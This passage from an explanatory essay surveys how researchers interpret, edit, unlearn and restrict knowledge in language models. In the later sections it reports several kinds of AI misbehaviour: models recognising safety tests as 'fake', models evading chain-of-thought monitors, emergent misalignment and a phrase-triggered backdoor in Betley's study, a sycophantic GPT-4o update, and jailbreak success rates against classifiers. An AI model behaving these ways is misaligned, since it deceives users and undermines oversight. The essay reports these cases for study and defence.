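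One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one unit becomes positive at an opening mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the opening mark by using the general quote detector as its key.
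3. The head copies the output of the unit that distinguishes the two kinds. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

The whole circuit consists of nine weights between twelve nodes. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also have other uses, but a person could check all 41 connections.

The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit is that they used it to predict a mistake. Another model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

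Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, both in training and in use, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

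Most individual weights remain unexplained even in sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's model, and for 9.6 per cent of those from a sparse version of the model trained on stories. Both figures are much higher than those for ordinary models, and the weights that are zero need no explanation.

One weakness of circuit searches is that they can find circuits for tasks the model had no reason to have learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then searched for a circuit that would produce "is" after a prompt about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten for the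 sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to female names in the reduced network but to male names in the full one. A search with enough parts to choose from can apparently assemble a neat mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Drori attributes this to the method of finding circuits, not to sparse training itself. The criticism is weaker for the bracket circuit, because a prediction based on that circuit correctly identified an error of the complete model.

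### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights of an ordinary network into parts so that each input needs only a few of them. For example, the linear associator's matrix for two memories, with the rows (4, 4, −2, −2) and (1, 1, 3, 3), can be split into two outer products, one for each memory, or into its two rows. Returning (2, 4) for the key k₁ takes both rows but only the first memory's outer product, since removing the other memory changes nothing for that input. The split into memories is therefore measurably better, because each input needs fewer parts.

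Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied this idea to toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, state three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026 writes every weight matrix as

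W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

with a small correction for whatever the sum misses. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

The 2026 version also deals with the kind of false mechanism that Drori found. Suppose two parts have opposite effects that cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary in a simple test, even though removing only one does damage. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the model still works when they remove the supposedly unnecessary parts in any combination, completely or partly. They can't try every combination, so during training they try random ones and use an adversarial search to find the most damaging ones.

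Researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts. About 10,000 of these parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the first character of an emoticon. The parts in attention layers typically extended across several heads, which suggests that a head isn't always the right unit to study.

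In one example, the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 55 per cent after the text "< u , v". Removing two parts of the feed-forward layers together reduced this to 5 per cent, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. A circuit of only 14 parts could predict the bracket, but it failed completely under adversarial removal. For the shorter text "< u", a circuit that accounted for such removals had 162 parts. Simple accounts of even a small model's behaviour may therefore leave out most of the calculation.

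The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues used only the parts that seemed necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training computation. A longer adversarial search could still find combinations of "unnecessary" parts whose removal severely damaged the output. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders to describe the feed-forward layers with the same accuracy, but this clear lead disappeared when the researchers gave both methods the same training goals. They also traced influences between parts without working out the complete calculation, so nobody could run their graphs in place of the model.

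Parameter decomposition stays closer to what the network stores than attribution graphs do, but researchers have applied it only to much smaller models. It also looks more practical than sparse training for studying existing networks, if it can be made to work at their scale.

### Words a model could say

Another approach looks for the part of a model's activations that it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a technique for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a vector h in the middle of the model, it calculates

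scores = W_U norm(J h)

where W_U is the model's last matrix, which gives a score to every token. The matrix J describes how a small change in h would change the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The highest scores therefore belong to words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The older method of turning vectors into words, which Geva and colleagues used to study facts, leaves out J and works poorly in early layers.

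When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model's answer contained only the numbers. Inside the model, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model represented its situation as a test. Removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully where it had not before.

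With these representations suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex internal reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, where many processes share a small amount of information. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the reportable representations occupy a band of intermediate layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, and the basic method finds only concepts that fit into a single token. The method is useful for identifying some of what the model is processing, but it does not translate the weights into readable concepts.

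### Is written reasoning a readable memory?

When a model writes out its reasoning, often called its chain of thought, a person can read the intermediate results the model uses, such as the order of the five cups after each swap. This text is a readable memory as long as the model depends on it. For an easier problem, the model can find the answer within its layers and write an explanation that has little to do with how it got there.

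Developers use other programs to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* recounts that OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well this works compared with earlier models. Several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

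According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the evidence that the model could evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary text, and it suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the idea that written steps serve as memory, since a model can more easily do without them on short problems.

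A different architecture could weaken that protection. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which leaves less legible traces. Recurrent-depth models reuse their layers, as looped models do, so they can take more steps before writing a token. The intermediate results stay in vectors that nobody can read directly. Forkast also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, scoring 60.9 per cent compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

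### A microprocessor without its manual

Neural networks are hard to read, but a machine with separate memory may not be easy to understand either. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that follows von Neumann's design. The Apple I used this processor, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and could record the state of every one while the machine started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

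They first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, because they form general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that different games use differently. A careless observer might have concluded that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

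Recording activity was just as misleading. The switching rates of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. A method that sorts transistors into types by their connections found several types, but the chip has only one physical type. Another method reduced all the activity to six patterns, some of which matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of the design, but none of the analyses recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

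Research on language models could run into the same problem, since it also relies on removing parts and recording activity. A "knowledge neuron" could be as misleading as a Donkey Kong transistor if researchers test it on too few tasks. But language model researchers can choose any input, and Jonas and Kording point out that simpler programs, such as one that repeats a single calculation, would have made their own experiments more informative. They studied the processor's transistors rather than the contents of its memory. Their experiment shows that separate memory isn't enough to make a machine understandable, but it doesn't test how much separate memory helps.

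### Addresses, names and source code

Jonas and Kording say that engineers understand the processor because they have a name for each module and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. Programmers understand software in much the same way. A programmer might write "interest = balance × rate", with a comment explaining where the rate comes from. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually replaces these names with registers and addresses and drops the comment. The finished program may contain only an instruction to multiply by the number at location 2,050. That number is 0.5, but nothing at the address shows whether it is an interest rate, a probability or the width of a line.

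Analysts can often work out what a program does without its source code, but it takes much longer than reading the code. A trained language model has no such source code to recover. Developers write the training program and choose the architecture, but gradient descent sets the weights without leaving names, comments or a design document.

Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim observe that such a network is interpretable because of how the tool builds it, not because of anything it learned. The network keeps its information in weights and computes with them, yet its designers know what the weights are for. Conversely, the rows in the table of DeepSeek's Engram module have addresses but are no easier to interpret than other weights.

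Addressed memory still makes it easier to test a guess. An analyst who suspects that location 2,050 contains the interest rate can change that number alone and see whether the interest changes. She can also have a debugger pause the program whenever it reads that location, then inspect the instruction that read it. She would learn very little from pausing an ordinary language model whenever it uses a particular weight, because it uses nearly all its weights for every token.

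## What does it mean for correcting, removing or restricting what a network has learned?

A database administrator can correct a fact by overwriting one record, and can use a log to restore the old entry if the correction was a mistake. Training a language model on a corrected fact also changes its answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have therefore looked for more selective changes to the weights, which they call model edits. A good edit makes the model give the new answer however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other subjects.

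### Giving one key a new value

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a linear associator, which maps keys to values. The key k* is the list of activations in the middle of the layer at the last token of the subject's name, and W maps it to the value Wk*. The edit must change W so that it maps k* to a new value, v*.

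If D is the change to the matrix, two conditions determine it:

1. The edited key must return the new value, so Dk* has to equal v* − Wk*. Call this difference δ.
2. Every other stored key k now returns a value that has moved by Dk. The sum of the squares of these movements should be as small as possible.

Minimising the sum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for a minimum with a side condition, gives DC = Λk*ᵀ. Here C is the sum of the outer products kkᵀ over all stored keys, and Λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the first condition then fixes Λ:

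D = δ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors. Meng and colleagues instead state the second condition in terms of errors on the stored pairs, which is equivalent if W already fits those pairs as well as any matrix can.

The matrix W = (2, 6) has two inputs and one output. It stores the value 2 for the key a = (1, 0) and the value 6 for the key b = (0.6, 0.8). To change the value for a to 7, we could add 5 times a to the matrix. The result, (7, 6), returns 7 for a but 9 instead of 6 for b, because the keys have a dot product of 0.6. ROME instead adds 5 times C⁻¹a. Here C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), so C⁻¹a is (1, −0.75). The resulting matrix, (7, 2.25), returns 7 for a and still returns 6 for b.

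*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that, in general, C⁻¹ shrinks the change along directions that many existing keys use and enlarges it along directions that few of them use. With two keys and two inputs, this protects the other key perfectly. The matrix that Meng and colleagues edited in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 inputs and far more keys than that, so an edit can only keep the total disturbance low. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so the researchers estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit takes only 8,000 numbers to describe, but unlike overwriting a single record, it can alter all of the matrix's 10 million weights.

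Meng and colleagues found k* by placing the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the activations at the end of the name. To find v*, they used gradient descent to adjust the vector itself, not the weights, until it made the model produce the new answer. They added a penalty to discourage vectors that changed what kind of thing the model took the subject to be.

They tested ROME on thousands of false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For other subjects, the desired answer is the true one.

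| Method | Wording used for the edit | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary training spread the new answer to similar subjects, and limiting the changes to the weights tied it to one wording. ROME largely avoided both problems. But Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain them. Each edit also works in only one direction, like the edit to Canada's capital.

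### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer for each individual fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and then edited each fact at nine layers.

Many of the facts seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, yet the edits still worked. On average, ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing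 result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, because knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for erasing it than for replacing it. Across all their tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that the vector at the subject's name gathers information over many layers, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can override what others have added. On this account, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited weights held the original fact, and it doesn't show whether that fact is still in the other layers. Causal tracing still helps show which activations carry a fact, and ROME works best at the position that tracing picked out, the last token of the subject. Hase and colleagues tested only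 short factual prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

### Facts that follow from other facts

If the footballer Lionel Messi changes clubs, the league he plays in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested 4,000 edits to language models for such consequences. Some questions combined the new fact with another, for example by asking for the profession of a singer's newly added sibling. Others checked whether facts that shouldn't change had stayed the same. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could state correctly before the edit.

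The three editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of fact. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, such as from "Prince" to "Prince Roger Nelson". The models did much worse on an edit's logical consequences, especially for famous subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. A popular subject appears in many more facts, so an edit has more consequences for the model to get wrong.

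Changing one fact in a database doesn't necessarily update related facts either. If the database stores the league only in the club's record, changing Messi's club is enough. If every player's record also includes the league, the league in Messi's record will conflict with the one in his new club's record until an administrator corrects it too. A language model probably learned many related facts from separate sentences, so it is more like the second database, but without a list of the places to correct.

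Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing the weights, by putting the new fact at the start of the prompt after the words "Imagine that". The model was left to infer what followed from the fact. Averaged over the three kinds of fact, this method scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. The prompt puts the fact in the key-value cache, where the model can combine it with the information in its weights. But another program has to store the fact and supply it every time it matters.

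### Realistic questions and repeated edits

Early tests made editing look nearly perfect, partly because the model received too much help. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct answers that three models had got wrong. Under the usual tests, the methods succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. When Llama 2 answered as it would in practice, the average fell to 38.5 per cent.

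Two features of the usual tests caused most of the difference. After each token, the tests gave the model the correct token to continue from, even if it had just produced a wrong one. They also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct answer. In one experiment on Llama 3, ROME scored 95.4 per cent with this cut-off and 47.8 per cent when the model ended its own answers. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model began with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

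An organisation that relies on edits would also need to make many of them. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 9 per cent. ROME corrected 55 to 70 per cent of answers when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, but only 0.1 per cent were right after all 1,000 edits. A form of ordinary training did best, at 23 to 53 per cent, but it disrupted most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. In a shorter series, each new batch of edits damaged the earlier ones, and later edits worked less well even when first made.

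The formula for ROME suggests one reason. C describes the keys of ordinary text, so it gives no special protection to the facts that somebody has just edited. Newer methods try to provide some. AlphaEdit, for example, allows only changes along directions that the keys to be protected don't use. The results since then are better but uneven:

- Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, put 1,000 facts into Llama 3 with three recent methods. After one of them, RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5 per cent of the time, but chose it only 41.9 per cent of the time in a multiple-choice test that also offered its old answer. AlphaEdit did well on both, at 78.0 and 79.4 per cent, though the model's general abilities declined as the edits accumulated.
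- *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests up to 40 edits in a row. On Llama 3.1 its own method led the alternatives up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3 per cent, but dropped to 59.2 per cent at 40.
- *HiEdit* (2026) selects different layers for different facts, and reports that both early and recent edits survived a series of 20,000. Other methods often produced garbled text or lost the earlier edits. The evidence for this comparison includes selected examples, and the comparison comes from the developers of the method.
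- In models that process images as well as text, *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a sharp decline in all methods after only 50 edits. By 250, two of them had fallen almost to zero on two models.

Writing an old value back into a database restores it exactly, but reversing an edit to a network can leave it less accurate than before. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 true facts into a model, replaced them with false ones, and then put the true ones back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the true answers 79.4 per cent of the time after the first round of edits, but only 56.8 per cent after the third.

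Keeping both the old fact and the new one, each with its date, is harder still. Siavoshian and colleagues trained shared adapters that could learn to give the right answer for each date a higher probability than the wrong one. But in one comparison, two versions produced the full right answers for both dates in only 25 and 33 per cent of the pairs, and in none at the interval left out of training. On present evidence, an external store is therefore a much safer choice than editing for facts that change often.

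### What it takes to say that a model has forgotten

People may want to remove information from a model rather than correct it, because the information is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Removing it is called unlearning, and researchers distinguish two standards for it.

Unlearning is exact if it is as likely to produce any given set of weights as training without the deleted data would be. The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts. The obvious method is to delete the data and train again from the beginning. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method that needs less computation. It divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by voting. With 20 equal parts, deleting one document means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. But each model also learns from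 only a twentieth of the data, which makes the method a poor choice for a large language model.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights and aims for a model that is close to a retrained one. Chuan Guo and colleagues gave a strict version in 2020. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S)

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Guo and colleagues could prove this for simple models, in which the effect of one example on the weights is easy to calculate. Methods for large language models come without such a proof, and researchers judge them by tests.

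One well-known method, from Nathaniel Li and colleagues in 2024, trains a model so that dangerous text produces meaningless activations in one layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. Before this training, a model with seven billion weights correctly answered 63.7 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Afterwards it answered 31.2 per cent correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and its score on general exam questions fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. But knowledge that approximate methods seem to have removed can often return. A low score shows that the model didn't give the right answers under the conditions of the test, but its weights may still contain them.

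Exact unlearning supports a stronger claim, that the deleted documents had no influence on the model. But the retrained model may still produce somebody's address if it also appears in a document that nobody deleted. An inspector can't confirm exact unlearning from the weights alone, because training with and without a given example can lead to the same weights, as Anvith Thudi and colleagues pointed out in 2022. The inspector would have to check the training procedure, so the developer would have to keep reliable records of the training data and of each training step.

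### Leaving the knowledge out

It may be easier to keep knowledge out of the weights than to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a large collection of text and others on a filtered version of it. The filter first used a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant. In one version, a small language model then selected which of those documents to remove.

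The filtered models did poorly on questions about the dangerous material, and the researchers saw no decline in their other abilities. The models also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge that were more than ten times as large as those that earlier safeguards, added after training, could withstand. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The filtered models' low scores are much better evidence of missing knowledge than low scores after approximate unlearning, because the filtering provides a known reason for the ignorance.

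Filtering has its own limits. It affects only what the weights hold, so a filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its context, as O'Brien and colleagues found. Developers have to decide what to exclude before they train, because a better filter doesn't change a model that has already learned the material. The filter may also miss some dangerous documents or, if it is too broad, remove biology that doctors and students need. And one model can't serve both a vaccine laboratory that should have the knowledge and a general public that should not.

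### Directing knowledge into removable weights

A developer could meet both needs by letting the model learn the material in a part of the network that can be taken out. Ordinary training gives no control over which weights change. Gradient routing, introduced by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2024, adds such control by multiplying each weight's gradient by a number that depends on the example:

change in weight i = −(step size) × mᵢ(x) × (gradient of the error for example x)

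If x is about virology, m might be 1 for a reserved block of weights and 0 for the others. The whole network still makes the prediction, but only the reserved block learns from the error. After training, the developers delete the block and usually train the remaining network a little more to repair incidental damage.

In one test, the researchers trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train one half of the list and the digits 5 to 9 to train the other. Another network could then reconstruct 5 to 9, but not 0 to 4, from the second half alone. The researchers also removed knowledge of chosen topics from small language models.

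Routing has an advantage over filtering when some documents are mislabelled. If a filter misses a document on virology, the whole model trains on it. With routing, the reserved block has already specialised in virology and helps to predict the missed document, so there is less error left for the other weights to learn from. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. With labelling errors, their version of routing removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method.

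Memorization sinks apply a similar idea to repeated passages. Gaurav Ghosal, Pratyush Maini and Aditi Raghunathan (2025) first showed why deleting such passages afterwards is difficult. When a memorised text resembles ordinary language, the weights that reproduce it become entangled with those that support language in general. Their design therefore adds units that only some documents can use:

1. Each document gets an identifier, which selects a small set of the extra units.
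2. The same set becomes active whenever the document appears again, alongside the units that all documents share.
3. After training, the developers remove all the extra units.

Training on other documents keeps changing the shared weights, which gradually erases the exact wording of any one text. A document's own units change much less between its appearances, so the wording accumulates there. The design worked in a model of about a billion weights, but it depends on recognising when a text is repeated. A novel quoted on hundreds of websites would appear in pieces under many identifiers, so the shared weights could still learn its popular passages.

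Both designs store part of a network's knowledge separately, somewhat as a database does, but they allow only coarse deletion. Developers can remove a topic or memorised wording they planned for, but removing one person's address later still requires editing or unlearning. Nobody has published results for the largest commercial models. Keeping knowledge separate can also reduce performance somewhat, since learning one subject normally improves a network's performance on related ones.

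### A small lesson with wide effects

Rules of conduct are harder to isolate in a network than facts, which at least have a subject and an answer. A bank's conventional program might contain a line requiring approval for payments above £500. A programmer can find that line, change the figure and read the surrounding code to see what else depends on it. A language model that refuses certain requests learned to do so from many examples, and it contains no line that states the rule.

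Training a network to behave differently in one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. The examples contained nothing about ethics, history or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned, compared with none from the original model. These included harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

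Models trained on secure code didn't show this effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a computer security lesson. The effect therefore depended partly on the assistant deceiving the user in the examples, not just on the flaws in the code. In another version, the code was insecure only when the request contained a certain phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

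The effect was weaker in most other models, and GPT-4o itself usually answered normally. But the experiment shows that narrow training data can have broad effects. Gradient descent changes the weights to make the training examples more probable, and they become more probable if the assistant becomes careless about security, but also if it becomes malicious in general.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same kind of broad change by adding one rank-one matrix to a single feed-forward layer. ROME's edits have the same form, but their key is designed to respond to a particular subject, such as Pierre Curie, and to avoid directions that other inputs use. If the key instead responds to something present in nearly every conversation, an edit of the same size alters the model's behaviour nearly everywhere. The number of weights changed, or the size of the change, is therefore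 a poor guide to how much behaviour will change.

### What developers can do instead

The tendency of training to spread beyond its examples also helps developers. They can't write out a rule for every request, but a model trained to refuse some dangerous requests usually refuses others that it has never seen. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples made models like those in Betley's experiment behave normally again. As with unlearning, researchers can confirm this only for the questions they test.

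Restoring an earlier version is more certain, because a digital copy of the weights is exact. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much and agreed with almost anything they wrote. Three days later it began replacing the update with the previous version, without first having to find out which weights were at fault. But restoring an earlier version also removes everything useful in the update, and it helps only if the copy was made before the fault appeared. A developer who has published a model's weights also can't take back the copies that others have made.

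The third option is to put limits in ordinary software outside the model. If a program that carries out payments rejects anything above £500, the limit holds whatever the model has learned, and a programmer can change it by editing one line. This works well for actions, which pass through a program that can check them. Text is harder to restrict this way because no simple rule separates a dangerous explanation from a harmless one.

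Developers therefore often use a second neural network to check the first. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described classifiers that examine what users write and what the model answers. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to get around the model's training, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. Since the classifiers are separate, developers can retrain them for a new threat without risking side effects in the main model. But the classifiers' rules are also stored in weights, so developers cannot read them as lines of code, and anyone who runs a copy of the main model on their own computer can leave the classifiers out.
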